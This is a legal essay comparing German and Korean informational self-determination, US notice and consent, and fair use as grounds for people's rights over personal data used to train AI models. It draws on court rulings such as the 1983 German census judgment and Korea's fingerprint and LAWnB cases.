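# Informational self-determination, notice and consent, and fair use as grounds for rights over AI training data

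## Personal data in AI training and three ways to judge its use

Developers train AI models such as the one behind ChatGPT on very large collections of text and images. Much of this material is about people, some of it written by themselves and a good deal by others. Legislators mostly drafted personal data and copyright laws with other uses in mind, so regulators and courts now have to work out how those laws apply to training. German and South Korean constitutional law starts from a right to informational self-determination, which lets each person decide, in principle, how others may use data about them. Practice in the United States starts from notice and consent, under which a company may use people's data if it told them so and they agreed, or at least did not refuse. Much of the American litigation over training, however, has centred on fair use, a defence in copyright law for some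 uses of protected works without permission.

Suppose Mina names her neighbour Jonas on a public forum and describes his illness. A developer later scrapes the forum, using a program to copy its pages automatically, and trains a language model on the text. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data subject, whom the data are about, from the data owner, who usually created the work and so holds the copyright, and the data uploader, who put it online. Jonas is a data subject, though he may not know that the post exists. Mina is the owner and uploader, and she is also a data subject because the post reveals where she lives and what she is willing to tell strangers about a neighbour.

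### How personal data reach a model

Mina's post was collected by scraping. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, put out its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation in July 2026. The guidelines list public registers, news sites, social media, discussion forums and personal blogs among the usual targets, and warn that people are often unaware of the copying. Developers need not do all the scraping themselves. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, archives huge numbers of web pages, and others filter its archives into training sets.

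Filtering does not reliably remove personal data. Hong and colleagues audited one such set, CommonPool, which holds 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. They found credit card and passport numbers in it and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show somebody's résumé. CommonPool's makers had supplied a tool that blurs faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it missed at least 100 million of them. The makers intended the set for academic research, and nobody outside the companies can tell which commercial models, if any, were trained on it. The audit is therefore better evidence of what web-scale collection gathers than of what any particular chatbot contains.

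Companies also hold data from their own users and customers. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies that six American developers had in place in May 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on their users' chats by default, and four appeared to use customer data from their other products too. Chats can reveal more than a search query or a form, because people explain themselves in conversation and upload documents. The policies allowed for training on health and biometric details that users disclosed. Developers have also scraped most of the English-language web and have turned to licensing material from publishers and other content providers. Governments hold records that public bodies may want to use for AI, and in July 2026 Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission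 (PIPC, 2026) issued privacy guidelines for public institutions adopting the technology.

The route Jonas's data took matters legally because he has no relationship with the company that trains on it, whereas a person who types something into a chatbot has at least some.

### What training does to the post

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The same text then serves as both input and expected output, and the test is how well the model predicts each token from the ones before it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), as quoted in HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

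Suppose Mina wrote "my neighbour Jonas has epilepsy", and that "epilepsy" is a single token. After "has", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave "epilepsy" a probability of 1%, the error is about 4.6; at 50%, it is about 0.7. A modern network has billions of weights, the numbers it uses to produce its output. For each weight, the training program calculates which direction of change would have reduced the error, and moves the weight very slightly that way. The program repeats this over the whole collection.

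Training on the post shifts the model's weights very slightly, as does training on every other document, so the weights hold no separate file of the post that someone could open and erase. Most single posts probably can't be recovered from the weights, though researchers have extracted memorised training passages, including personal details, from ChatGPT. Jonas faces two practical difficulties. Deleting Mina's post or the developer's copy of the dataset does not change the trained weights. The model can also produce a statement about Jonas that nobody ever wrote, because it generates likely continuations of a text.

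### The legal vocabulary

Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) uses the term "personal information" for much the same thing. In KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), the English translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, the definition covers living individuals and includes information that someone could easily combine with other information to identify them, taking account of time, cost and technology. A text about Jonas would therefore still be personal data if Mina merely called him "the man at number 12", or if a developer replaced his name with a code and kept the key. Both laws treat such pseudonymised data as personal and exclude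 only anonymised data, which nobody can link to a person by reasonably available means.

Under the GDPR and PIPA, any use of personal data needs a legal basis from the statute's list. The GDPR lists six and PIPA seven. Consent comes first on both lists but does not rank above the other grounds, which include performing a contract with the person, complying with a legal duty and protecting somebody's life. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Consent is therefore an opt-in, meaning that a use relying on it is barred until the person agrees. Under an opt-out, the use goes ahead until the person refuses. Most of the companies that King and colleagues studied train on chats this way, and some offered no opt-out.

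Consent is close to useless as a legal basis for scraping personal data. A developer copying millions of pages has no dealings with the people on them and usually could not find them to ask. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, reports the EDPB's view that consent will likely be unavailable, and that making data public does not amount to agreeing to scraping. Developers therefore turn to legitimate interests, a basis that does not require consent. The EDPB sets three conditions, all of which must be met: the developer must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence. Korea's approach is similar; according to KLRI, the PIPC published a guide in July 2024 that accepts legitimate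 interests as a possible basis for training on publicly available personal information.

The two statutes balance these interests differently, however. Article 6 of the GDPR allows the developer to proceed unless the person's interests override its own, while Article 15 of PIPA requires the developer's interest to be "manifestly superior" to the person's rights. On a literal reading, an evenly balanced case goes to the developer in Europe and to the person in Korea, although practice may differ from the wording.

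Purpose limitation restricts the reuse of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. It applies most plainly when a company wants to train on posts or messages that it collected from its own users to run a service. The GDPR allows a new purpose if it is compatible with the old one, judged by factors including the link between the two, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. Korea's test is stricter on paper. According to Shin & Kim, a Seoul law firm, a developer may keep relying on its first legal basis for user data as long as training stays within the original purpose. Beyond that, it needs another legal basis or a separate consent. The PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) describes this requirement as a practical obstacle for developers, and the new law relaxes it.

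Because Jonas's data concern his illness, Article 9 of the GDPR also applies. It prohibits processing data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few similar matters unless there is a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests alone are not enough. This is a problem for anyone scraping forums, where people often discuss illnesses. In its draft, the EDPB suggests a possible solution for sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally despite real measures to exclude them. The EDPB draws on a ruling of the EU's highest court, *GC and Others*, but says developers must examine case by case whether the court's reasoning applies.

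### Three starting points

Informational self-determination got its name in German law from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), which concerned a national census. The court held that human dignity and the right to develop one's personality give individuals the authority, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of their data. It allowed the state to restrict this right by statute for an overriding public interest. The right protects the person the data are about, so Jonas has it regardless of who wrote the data down and whether he ever dealt with the developer. The GDPR and PIPA are ordinary legislation and bind private companies as well, but they share much of this outlook. PIPA's first article names the dignity and value of the individual as its aim.

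Notice and consent protects an agreement between a company and its customer. The company publishes a privacy policy, the customer uses the service, and the company must then keep to the policy. King and colleagues trace the model to the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair and deceptive business conduct and to a set of principles known as the Fair Information Practices. They object that the model leaves customers to investigate each company themselves. State laws have added some rights. California's privacy act, the broadest of these laws, lets residents opt out of the sale or sharing of their information and ask for its correction or deletion, but it does not prohibit collection as such. Notice and consent also involves only the people who made the agreement. If the forum's terms let it pass posts on to AI developers, Mina may have accepted those terms, but nobody asked Jonas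 to accept anything.

Fair use is a limit on copyright, which protects an author's work, and is not a privacy rule. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act, in the official text on govinfo, provides that the fair use of a work for purposes such as criticism, teaching or research does not infringe copyright. The University of Rochester summarises the four factors that courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. None of these factors concerns the people the work describes. Copyright covers Mina's sentences but doesn't stop anyone from repeating the fact of Jonas's illness. A developer who bought a licence from Mina would have no copyright problem, but its position towards Jonas would be unchanged. Fair use belongs in a discussion of personal data mainly because US copyright suits were the clearest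 legal resistance to scraping when King and colleagues wrote. A ruling in such a suit may decide whether a company can keep a model full of personal data, even if no one in the case has raised the issue of personal data.

European and Korean statutes and American practice all use consent, but they differ on why a person has a say and on what protection remains without consent, which is the normal situation with scraped text. Under the GDPR and PIPA, the developer still needs another legal basis, and the person can still learn of the use, object to it and demand correction or erasure. Where the right rests on a bargain, a person who never made one has much less protection. California's act also excludes most publicly available information, such as public records and social media profiles. The exclusion applies less clearly to a neighbour's disclosure on a forum than it would to Jonas's own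 profile, but he could not count on the act. In copyright, fair use becomes a question only when permission is missing, and only Mina's permission was ever relevant.

### Three questions about one post

The GDPR gives Mina and Jonas a right to object, for reasons arising from their particular situation, when a developer relies on legitimate interests. The developer must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override theirs. But they can object only if they know about the use. A developer that did not get the data from the people concerned must normally inform them within a month, but the GDPR lifts this duty where informing them would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts that this exception may cover individual notices about scraping. Under Article 20 of PIPA, a developer that scraped the post would normally have to tell Jonas its source only if he asks. The forum's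 operator controls robots.txt, the file websites use to ask crawlers not to copy their pages, and the law does not require crawlers to obey it. CommonPool drew on archives from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to use that file against AI crawlers.

Whether either can be removed from the model depends partly on who holds the copy. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of links to images with their captions. One of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset contained only links. A trained model doesn't keep the links, and in most cases it holds no identifiable copy either. The GDPR's right to erasure applies when, for instance, a person's objection succeeds or the use was unlawful, but it covers only personal data, and whether weights contain any is disputed. Someone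 who consented to training may withdraw at any time, but withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of earlier use, and by then the training may be over.

The last question is who is responsible for what the model says about Jonas. Mina wrote the post, the forum published it, the developer trained on it, and perhaps another company runs the chatbot that repeats it. The GDPR makes the controller responsible, meaning whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. Sidley notes that a developer is independently responsible for its own use of data even when it acquired the dataset from someone else, so the developer could not avoid responsibility by blaming Mina. The GDPR also requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to correct them on request. That duty is easier to apply when the chatbot repeats Mina's post, true or false, than when it says Jonas has an illness that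 neither Mina nor anyone else mentioned.

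## Germany's 1983 census judgment

The right that Jonas could invoke against a developer began with a dispute over a census questionnaire. West Germany had last held a census in May 1970, and by the early 1980s the authorities considered the figures they used to plan housing and transport out of date. Parliament unanimously passed the Census Act of March 1982, which called for a new count in the spring of 1983. According to *Census Act, BVerfGE 65, 1* (2013), an older English translation of the judgment that the German non-profit group freiheitsfoo put online, officials would hand out the forms from 18 April and collect them by early May.

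People had to answer or risk a fine. The form covered name, address, date of birth, marital status, nationality, membership of a religious community, main source of income, education, occupation, working hours, and how people travelled to work and how long it took. Other questions covered homes, including heating and monthly rent, and employers had to report staff numbers and total wages. Little of this was intimate. The main problem was section 9 of the Act, which set out what the authorities could do with the answers. Municipalities could compare them with the civil register, the official record of who lives where, and correct the register. The statistical offices could pass individual records, without names, to ministries that needed them for their work, and to municipalities for purposes such as town planning and environmental protection. These records could still contain an address,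 a date of birth and a job, so it was seldom hard to identify the person.

Thirty people challenged the census law, in six sets of proceedings, before the forms arrived. The Federal Constitutional Court usually hears a citizen's challenge to a law only after an official has applied it. It made an exception because officials would have applied the census law to the whole population within about two weeks, too little time for the lower courts to deal with objections properly.

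In December 1983 the court upheld the census questions but struck down most of the data transfers. It accepted that a voluntary sample survey would produce too many errors to replace a full count, and it found nothing unconstitutional in asking about religion or housing. It voided the comparison with the civil register and the transfers to ministries and municipalities. It allowed transfers for scientific purposes, without names or addresses, because researchers are generally not interested in the individual. Parliament also had to add protections before the count could go ahead. Officials had to tell people their rights in writing and delete names and other identifiers as early as possible, and census-takers could not work in the immediate neighbourhood of their own homes.

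### From personality and dignity to data

The German constitution, the Basic Law, had no article on personal data. Article 2(1) protects the free development of one's personality and Article 1(1) protects human dignity, and the court had long read the two together as a general right of personality. Until 1983, the part of this right most relevant to data was a right to privacy, which the judges pictured as a space closed to the outside world. *Realizing the Complexity of Data Protection* (Albers, 2014) describes two criticisms of that picture. The first is that what counts as private depends on who receives the information, since a patient tells a doctor things that an employer should not hear. The second is that the harm depends less on where the data came from than on how someone later uses them.

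Albers (2026), in *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law*, traces another approach to a 1972 report by Wilhelm Steinmüller and other German scholars. They followed the American scholar Alan Westin in defining privacy as a person's claim to determine when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Their report proposed legal control over each phase of data processing. It also contained ideas about regulating data handling by institutions as a whole, which later law largely dropped.

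The court based its argument on what computers had made possible. Officials could now store facts about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with other collections into a profile whose accuracy the person could not adequately check. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to plan and decide. Someone who fears that the authorities record unusual behaviour will avoid it, and someone who expects a list of those present at a demonstration may stay at home. This also harms democracy, which relies on citizens who take part. The court therefore concluded that individuals have the power, in principle, to decide about their own data.

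The judges' argument rests on plausibility. They cited no evidence that a census keeps anyone away from demonstrations, and they did not claim that the 1983 form would. They were concerned with what a state could do once people could no longer follow what happened to their data.

The court therefore could not sort data into harmless and sensitive kinds by content alone. A person's route to work reveals little on a census form but may reveal more when linked to a list of political meetings. Since computers make such links easy, the court held that under automatic processing no data can be assumed to be insignificant, and that sensitivity can be judged only once the purpose and the possible links are known. That reasoning suits scraped text, much of which is trivial line by line.

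### The test for limits

The court held that individuals do not have absolute control over their personal data, because the data are a picture of social life and do not belong to the person alone. People who live among others therefore have to accept some restrictions, and the thirty complainants won no right to leave the census form blank.

A restriction must serve an overriding public interest and rest on a statute clear enough for citizens to see what it permits. It must also be proportionate, meaning that it is suitable and necessary for its purpose and that the burden on the person is not out of proportion to the gain. Parliament must add organisational and procedural safeguards, including duties to notify people, answer their questions and delete data, and oversight by independent data protection officers. For data that still identify people, the statute must also define the purpose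 precisely for each subject area it covers. Officials may not stockpile such data for undefined purposes.

Statistics are the main exception to this last rule. Nobody can predict every use of population statistics, and the court thought that a welfare state could not plan without them. It therefore let the authorities collect census data for many purposes, including future ones. To compensate, they had to keep the answers strictly confidential, remove identifying details as early as possible, and keep the data out of ordinary administration for as long as anyone could trace a record to a person.

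Section 9 failed because parliament had tried to use the same answers for both statistics and administration. Census answers could be used to correct the civil register, and since registration offices pass data on to other agencies, citizens could not foresee where their answers would end up. Parliament had forbidden the authorities to use the answers against the individual, but the court considered this protection too weak. The court also reasoned that if people suspect the statistical office of sharing their answers with other authorities, some will lie on the form, making the statistics less accurate.

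### How the right reaches private companies

The 1983 case was against the state, whereas the developer that scraped Mina's forum is a company with fundamental rights of its own. The Federal Constitutional Court explained how the right applies between private parties in *Right to be forgotten I* (2019), an order about a magazine archive. The complainant had shot two people dead on a yacht in 1981 and received a life sentence. *Der Spiegel* named him in three articles at the time and put them online in 1999. After his release in 2002, the articles were among the top results when anyone searched for his name. He sued, and Germany's highest civil court ruled for the magazine. The constitutional court overturned that ruling and held that the civil judges had to consider how much time had passed, and whether the magazine could keep the articles out of searches for his name without deleting them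 from its archive.

Fundamental rights affect such disputes through what German lawyers call indirect horizontal effect. They do not bind the company directly, but a civil court must take them into account when it interprets private law, especially where the wording is open. When the state handles a citizen's data, only the state has to justify itself, so every step needs a statute and a purpose. In a dispute between private parties, the company can invoke its own freedom to gather and use information, including for new purposes, and the court has to reconcile the two positions case by case.

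Between private parties, the individual's right is weaker than in the 1983 formula. The Federal Constitutional Court held that people have no general, let alone unconditional, right to determine how their data is used. They have a right to "substantial influence" over the context and manner in which others can obtain and use it, and the extent of that influence depends on the circumstances. The court noted that private companies increasingly provide basic services that rely on extensive data collection and that people can hardly avoid. Where a company is as dominant as a state, or provides the framework in which the public communicates, its duties can come close to the state's or even equal them. Strict purpose limits and consent requirements may then be constitutionally necessary.

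The passages on companies are a considered statement of doctrine, but they did not decide the murderer's case. The court distinguished informational self-determination from another part of the right of personality, which protects people against damaging statements about them. Informational self-determination is aimed at opaque processing, in which others use a person's data to assign them characteristics or a profile that they cannot influence. The man complained about articles that he could read like everybody else, so the protection against damaging statements applied.

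A second order of the same day, *Right to be forgotten II* (2019), restricts their reach. In it, the Federal Constitutional Court held that where EU law is fully harmonised, only EU fundamental rights provide the standard of review. The Basic Law still applies where EU law leaves member states some room, as it does for journalism. Most of the GDPR's conditions for using personal data are uniform across the Union, so a dispute such as the one over Meta's training on public posts, heard by a court in Cologne, is decided mainly under EU law. The German doctrine has influenced that law, but a complainant cannot simply rely on the census judgment against a developer.

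### New knowledge from old data

The most useful decision for thinking about AI concerns police data analysis. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It combined previously separate police databases with telephone traffic data and material extracted from seized phones. By the hearing in December 2022, about 2,100 people had access, and the police used the platform in some 14,000 cases a year. Around 12,000 of these were precautionary searches to prevent crimes, which required no specific danger. Hamburg had passed a nearly identical law but had never applied it. Its parliament had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation", mainly to make clear that self-learning algorithms were not to evaluate the data on their own.

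The police already held all of this material lawfully. The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless found in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that the analysis interfered with the rights of everyone whose data it used, for two reasons. First, the police were using data beyond the occasion for which they had collected them, so the principle of purpose limitation from the 1983 judgment applied. Second, analysis can produce new knowledge that is not visible in any single file. By linking data sets and relying on mere correlations, software can generate suspicions and something close to a full profile. This can burden a person more than the original collection did, so it needs its own justification.

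The court explained why purpose limitation might no longer be enough. The principle dates from a time when people read and linked data themselves, and the work involved limited what they could find out. Police forces buy software because it removes that limit.

The more serious the interference, the stronger the justification must be, and the Federal Constitutional Court set out what makes an interference more or less serious. It is slight when the police look up a named person in a few narrow sources. It grows with the quantity and variety of the data, with access to the internet or to biometric data, and with the likelihood of including people who have done nothing to attract attention. A search that starts from a known fact is a less serious interference than an open-ended search for statistical anomalies. Error rates, the risk of discrimination and the difficulty of checking how the software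 reached its results also count. The court gave some weight, as reducing the seriousness, to the fact that a comparison may take seconds and have no consequences for the great majority, whose data produce no match.

The judges also addressed self-learning systems, which can refine police profiles or create new ones and, in the process, move so far from what the programmers wrote that the results are hard to check. The police may use such systems only with special procedural safeguards. The judges did not decide whether the two states' existing safeguards were good enough for AI, because the complainants had not properly raised the point.

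The court found the precautionary part of both laws unconstitutional. That part let the police apply practically any method to almost any data, and an interference that serious requires at least an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life. Hamburg's provision was void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions that included a written explanation in every case and the exclusion of data from bugged homes and telephone surveillance. The court judged both laws by what their wording permitted, so it did not matter that Hamburg had never run a search.

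### Is it a property right?

The legal scholar Ralf Poscher (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*, argues that the doctrine went wrong from the start. The court described the right as a power to determine when and within what limits others learn about one's life, much as an owner decides who may use her land. Data are unlike land because any number of people can know the same fact. Poscher thinks the court has noticed this, but the right has kept its property-like form. Every act of collecting, storing or linking personal data is therefore an infringement, as any use of property without consent would be. When a police scanner reads a number plate, that is one infringement, and checking the plate against a list of stolen cars is another. Similarly, the EU's highest court held in 2020 that retaining people's location data interferes with their rights even if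 the data are not sensitive and nobody has suffered any inconvenience. Poscher finds it exaggerated to speak of millions of violations taking place in a processor in fractions of a second.

In this account, the approach fails completely with AI because it depends on justifying each step, and no one knows which data a self-learning system used, how often, or in combination with what. For the training of a language model, this seems to me only half right. A developer can record which documents went into a training run and how many times, but can't easily trace what any one document contributed to the weights, or on what basis the finished model produces a statement about Jonas.

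Poscher argues instead, as he did earlier in *The Right to Data Protection* (2017), that there is no independent right to data protection. In his view, every other fundamental right protects people against the misuse of their data, and does so unusually early. People normally cannot go to court merely because police habits make it more likely that officers will one day break up a demonstration. With data, these rights apply at the stage of abstract danger, before anyone has misused the data or is about to. Poscher finds this approach in the census judgment, where the example was freedom of assembly, and in the EU court's habit of citing the right to data protection together with another right, usually privacy.

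On this view, an AI system should be judged by which right it endangers, and how much. Some dangers would be too small to count. German courts do not order a city to fell healthy trees because a storm might bring one down, and Poscher would treat minor digital risks the same way. When Poscher was vice-dean of a law faculty, the university's alumni network refused to hand over the addresses of the faculty's own graduates because they had not consented in writing. Poscher considers this refusal correct under the traditional approach, and absurd. A face-recognition system that leads to a wrongful arrest, by contrast, endangers liberty, and the law should require the police to find other evidence before acting on a match.

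Defenders of the right have answered in different ways. Benedikt Buchner (2017), in *Is there a Right to One's Own Personal Data?*, embraces the comparison with property. He argues that an exclusive right need not be a monopoly, since copyright leaves ideas free for everyone and data protection can draw a similar line. Such a right would also not be to blame for turning personal data into merchandise, because people already gladly trade their data for companies' services. Only abolishing consent would stop this trade, and Buchner considers abolition paternalistic. He thinks people need a strong bargaining position in a market run by companies like Facebook. I find the analogy with copyright weakest for scraping. Copyright can be assigned to whoever created a work, but Mina's post is about two people, and neither of them created the fact of Jonas's illness. A bargaining position is also little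 use to people whose data is scraped, because the scrapers don't intend to bargain with them.

Others keep the right but reject reading it as property. Spiros Simitis and Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, whom Buchner is answering, regarded informational self-determination as a condition of a free and democratic society and thought it a mistake to reduce it to control over data. Albers agrees with Poscher that the right took on the shape of property, but still holds that data protection is something distinct, a bundle of guarantees on two levels. The first level is a claim to appropriate regulation of data handling, and the second adds requirements from whichever particular right is affected. By contrast, Svenja Behrendt's *Entzauberung des Rechts auf informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (2023), or "Demystification of the Right to Informational Self-Determination", argues that the theory of norms cannot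 justify the right.

The court has not adopted any of these positions. Poscher's remark that its recent decisions no longer use the property-like formula is too strong, because the 2019 order repeats the power to decide on the disclosure and use of one's data, citing 1983, before denying that it applies in full between private parties. In 2023 the judges still treated each use as an interference, but they graded interferences so finely that a trivial one needs little justification, which weakens much of the complaint about millions of violations. Their list of what makes an analysis serious, from the sources of the data to the error rate, is also close to the kind of system-wide risk assessment that Poscher recommends. The remaining difference is that the court requires the user of the data to justify itself from the outset, while Poscher would first require somebody to show a danger above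 the threshold.

### Applying the doctrine to a training run

None of these decisions concerned training a language model, so applying them to training is an extrapolation. The simplest case is a public body. Suppose a German state wanted to train a model on its social services' case files. Officials collected the data to decide on benefits, so training would be a change of purpose and would need a statute that clearly allowed it. Building a useful general model would hardly count as a precise purpose.

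The state might then appeal to the exception for statistics, since training, like a census, aims to learn general patterns and nobody can list all the later uses. But the court allowed open purposes only because the results would no longer be about individuals, and a model that can repeat a claimant's diagnosis does not meet that condition. The state would probably have to remove names and other identifiers before training and test whether the model still reproduced individual cases. It would also have to keep case workers from asking the model about particular people, because the 1983 judges objected to the same mixture of statistics and administration in section 9.

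The 2023 decision adds the question of what new information the model can reveal. Training is an open-ended search for correlations in a very large body of text. The method is hard to check, and nearly all the people described have given no cause for it. Each of these points makes the interference more serious. But training itself leads to no official action against anyone, and a statute could reduce the severity further by excluding health records or restricting who may use the model. I expect the outcome would depend heavily on such restrictions, as it did for the police.

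The demands on a private developer are looser. It needs no special statute, and courts also weigh its freedom to use information for new purposes. In Jonas's favor, he had no dealings with the company, could not have avoided the use, and cannot follow what it does with the text. A dominant platform training on its own users' posts would be closer to the state's position, so a German court applying the Basic Law might insist on narrow purposes or on consent. The doctrine does not generally require a small company with a scraped data set to ask first, but it does support an effective right to object, since without one it is difficult to see what "substantial influence" would mean.

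The finished model's output about Jonas does not fit neatly into the court's scheme. If a stranger reads in a chatbot's answer that Jonas has epilepsy, the sentence is as readable as a magazine article, which would point to the right against damaging statements. But the sentence also comes from opaque processing that assigns a characteristic to a person, which is how the court described the concern of informational self-determination. Jonas might be able to rely on both rights. Removing the information is harder. The 1983 deletion duties applied to names and numbers on file, which a clerk could find and destroy, and the judges wanted that done as early as possible. For a language model, the corresponding moment is before training begins, when someone can still strike a name from Mina's post.

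## Korea's top courts on fingerprints, public profiles and airport face data

South Korea's two highest courts both recognise a person's right to decide how others use data about them. The Constitutional Court reviews statutes and acts of government, while the Supreme Court decides ordinary lawsuits, including those between a person and a company. The Supreme Court defines the right as the power to determine when, to whom and how far information about oneself becomes known and is used, which is close to the German formula of 1983. Neither court has yet ruled on whether a developer may train an AI model on personal data without consent. A petition over face images from airport immigration checks raised the question directly, but it ended in February 2026 without an answer. The implications of Korean constitutional law for training therefore have to be inferred mostly from older rulings on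 fingerprints and on a professor's online profile.

### Fingerprints for the identity card

Korean citizens apply for a resident registration card when they turn 17, and the application form requires prints of all ten fingers. The practice began in 1968 with thumbprints only. According to Daum's *Controversy over fingerprints*, a column on a Korean news portal, it was a response to an attempted attack on the presidential residence by North Korean commandos. The police store the prints digitally and use them in criminal investigations.

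On 26 May 2005 the Constitutional Court ruled on both the form and the police database in case 99Hun-Ma513. Korea's constitution does not mention informational self-determination. The judges found support for the right in Article 10, which protects human dignity and the pursuit of happiness, in Article 17, which protects privacy, and in the constitution's democratic principles. They thought that none of these covered it completely, so they recognised it as an independent right. The German court had instead placed it inside the general right of personality.

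Article 37(2) of the Korean constitution lets the state restrict rights by statute, within limits. The Constitutional Court applies nearly the same proportionality test as the German judges, under which a restriction fails if a milder measure would serve the aim as well. The Court's *Case on Putting Ten Fingerprints on Application for Issuance of Resident Registration* (2015), an English summary of a later ruling, recounts the 2005 decision that upheld fingerprinting. The majority found a legal basis in the Resident Registration Act and in a statute on personal information held by public institutions. It considered prints from everyone aged 17 or over the most accurate, convenient and efficient means of identifying people, and saw no alternative. It also held that the intrusion did not outweigh the public interest in criminal investigation. Three of the nine judges dissented. Daum quotes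 their complaint that the system put "the convenience of administration before the basic rights of the people".

The question of whether a milder alternative existed decided the case, and the answer depended on how broadly the majority described the state's aim. If the aim is to identify anybody at all as accurately as possible, every smaller collection is less effective, so no milder means will suffice. The German court had reasoned similarly when it preferred a full census to a voluntary sample.

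The two courts differed over how the authorities could reuse the data. The German judges had stopped officials from using census answers to correct the civil register. The Korean majority relied on general statutes about public records to let the police search fingerprints that people had given for an identity card. The German test would probably have required parliament to pass a provision that expressly allowed such searches and stated their purpose.

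A group of 17-year-olds who had refused to apply for the card brought a new challenge, and in May 2015 the Court upheld fingerprinting again, by the same vote of six to three. This time the majority explained that it considered fingerprints relatively harmless because they identify a person but reveal nothing that could be used to assess their character, body, social position or finances. It therefore did not treat them as sensitive in the way other biometric data are. The judges conceded that it would be "desirable" for statutes to state more clearly who collects prints, for what purpose and within what limits, but they did not require it.

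In 1983 the German judges had rejected that way of grading data because they considered what the data was for and what it could be linked to. A fingerprint, for example, reveals nothing about a person's character, but in a police database it can link that person to any object found at a crime scene, which is why the police want it.

The 2015 dissenters, Justices Lee Jung-Mi, Kim Yi-Su and Lee Jin-Sung, came closer to the German view. They argued that the law must strictly define how fingerprints may be used, because people cannot change them. In their opinion, the state did not need all ten prints for administration, and the police had no legal basis for using them to investigate crime. They also objected that the rule covered all adults without limit. Similar criticism had followed the first decision. *지문강제날인제도의 헌법적 문제점과 헌법의 세계화* ("Constitutional problems of compulsory fingerprinting and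 the globalisation of constitutions", 2008) reports that many Korean scholars regard the system as an excessive and unconstitutional restriction of the right.

The Taiwan Constitutional Court reached the opposite result four months after the Korean decision of 2005. Its *J.Y. Interpretation No. 603* (2005) treated fingerprints as important personal information and allowed restrictions only through clear and unambiguous statutes. The court struck down the law on fingerprints for identity cards because it did not state what the prints were for. Korean law had a similar gap, but the majority in Seoul relied on general legislation to fill it.

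### When the right prevailed

The Constitutional Court has also ruled against the state. Every Korean has a resident registration number, and the law at first let nobody change it, even after a data leak. On 23 December 2015 the Court held that this rule violated informational self-determination. According to *주민등록법 제7조 헌법불합치결정과 개정 법률에 관한 연구*, a Korean study of the ruling, the judges accepted that the numbering system had a legitimate aim and was suited to it. But they found that parliament had not considered the harm that leaks and misuse can cause, so the rule was not the least restrictive means. They left the law in force until the end of 2017 so that parliament could amend it, and in May 2016 parliament passed an amendment that lets a committee approve a new number.

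A July 2022 decision added a notice requirement that matters more for AI. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Request for Communications Data by Investigative Agencies* (2022) concerned a law that let prosecutors, police and intelligence agencies ask telephone companies, without a warrant, for a subscriber's name, address, resident registration number and similar details. Subscribers could find out only by asking their company, and the complainants said investigators had obtained one person's details seven times. According to the headnotes in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *통신자료 취득행위 위헌확인 등* (2022), the Korean text of the same ruling, the law restricted informational self-determination but passed the proportionality test. It failed the separate due process requirement because investigators never had to tell subscribers afterwards. Parliament had until the end of 2023 to correct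 the law.

Under the ruling, an otherwise acceptable use of data can still be unconstitutional if the people concerned never learn of it. Due process binds the state, so Jonas could not simply cite the ruling against a private developer. A ministry that trained a model on citizens' files would have to take it into account.

### A professor's profile on a paid website

The Supreme Court of Korea's leading judgment on published data, *2014다235080 부당이득금반환* (2016), concerned a claim for unjust enrichment. Lawyers usually name it after the defendant, LAWnB, a company that ran a legal information website. The claimant had taught law at the same public university since 1990. In December 2010 LAWnB added an entry on him to its directory of legal professionals, with his photograph, name, sex, year of birth, post, education and career. His department's website already showed all of this except the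 year of birth, which the company found in a 1992 directory of university teachers and a 1999 faculty handbook. Customers paid for the website as a whole and could not buy single profiles. LAWnB received the professor's statement of claim on 18 June 2012 and deleted the entry around 30 July.

In November 2014 an appeal panel of the Seoul Central District Court held that LAWnB had acted unlawfully and awarded the professor part of the compensation he sought for distress. *Landmark Korean privacy case*, by LAWnB's law firm Shin & Kim, attributes this ruling to the Seoul High Court, but the Supreme Court's text names the district court. The panel's decision depended on motive. According to Son Hyeung-Soeb (손형섭, 2019), in *홈페이지에 공개된 개인정보와 인격권* ("Personal information published on a website and personality rights"), the panel held that anyone may normally collect published personal data and pass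 them on for non-commercial purposes, but that doing so for profit, outside the proper work of the press, is normally unlawful without the person's consent.

The Supreme Court overturned the ruling on 17 August 2016 and held that a profit motive alone does not make the use unlawful. It decided the constitutional question and the PIPA question separately.

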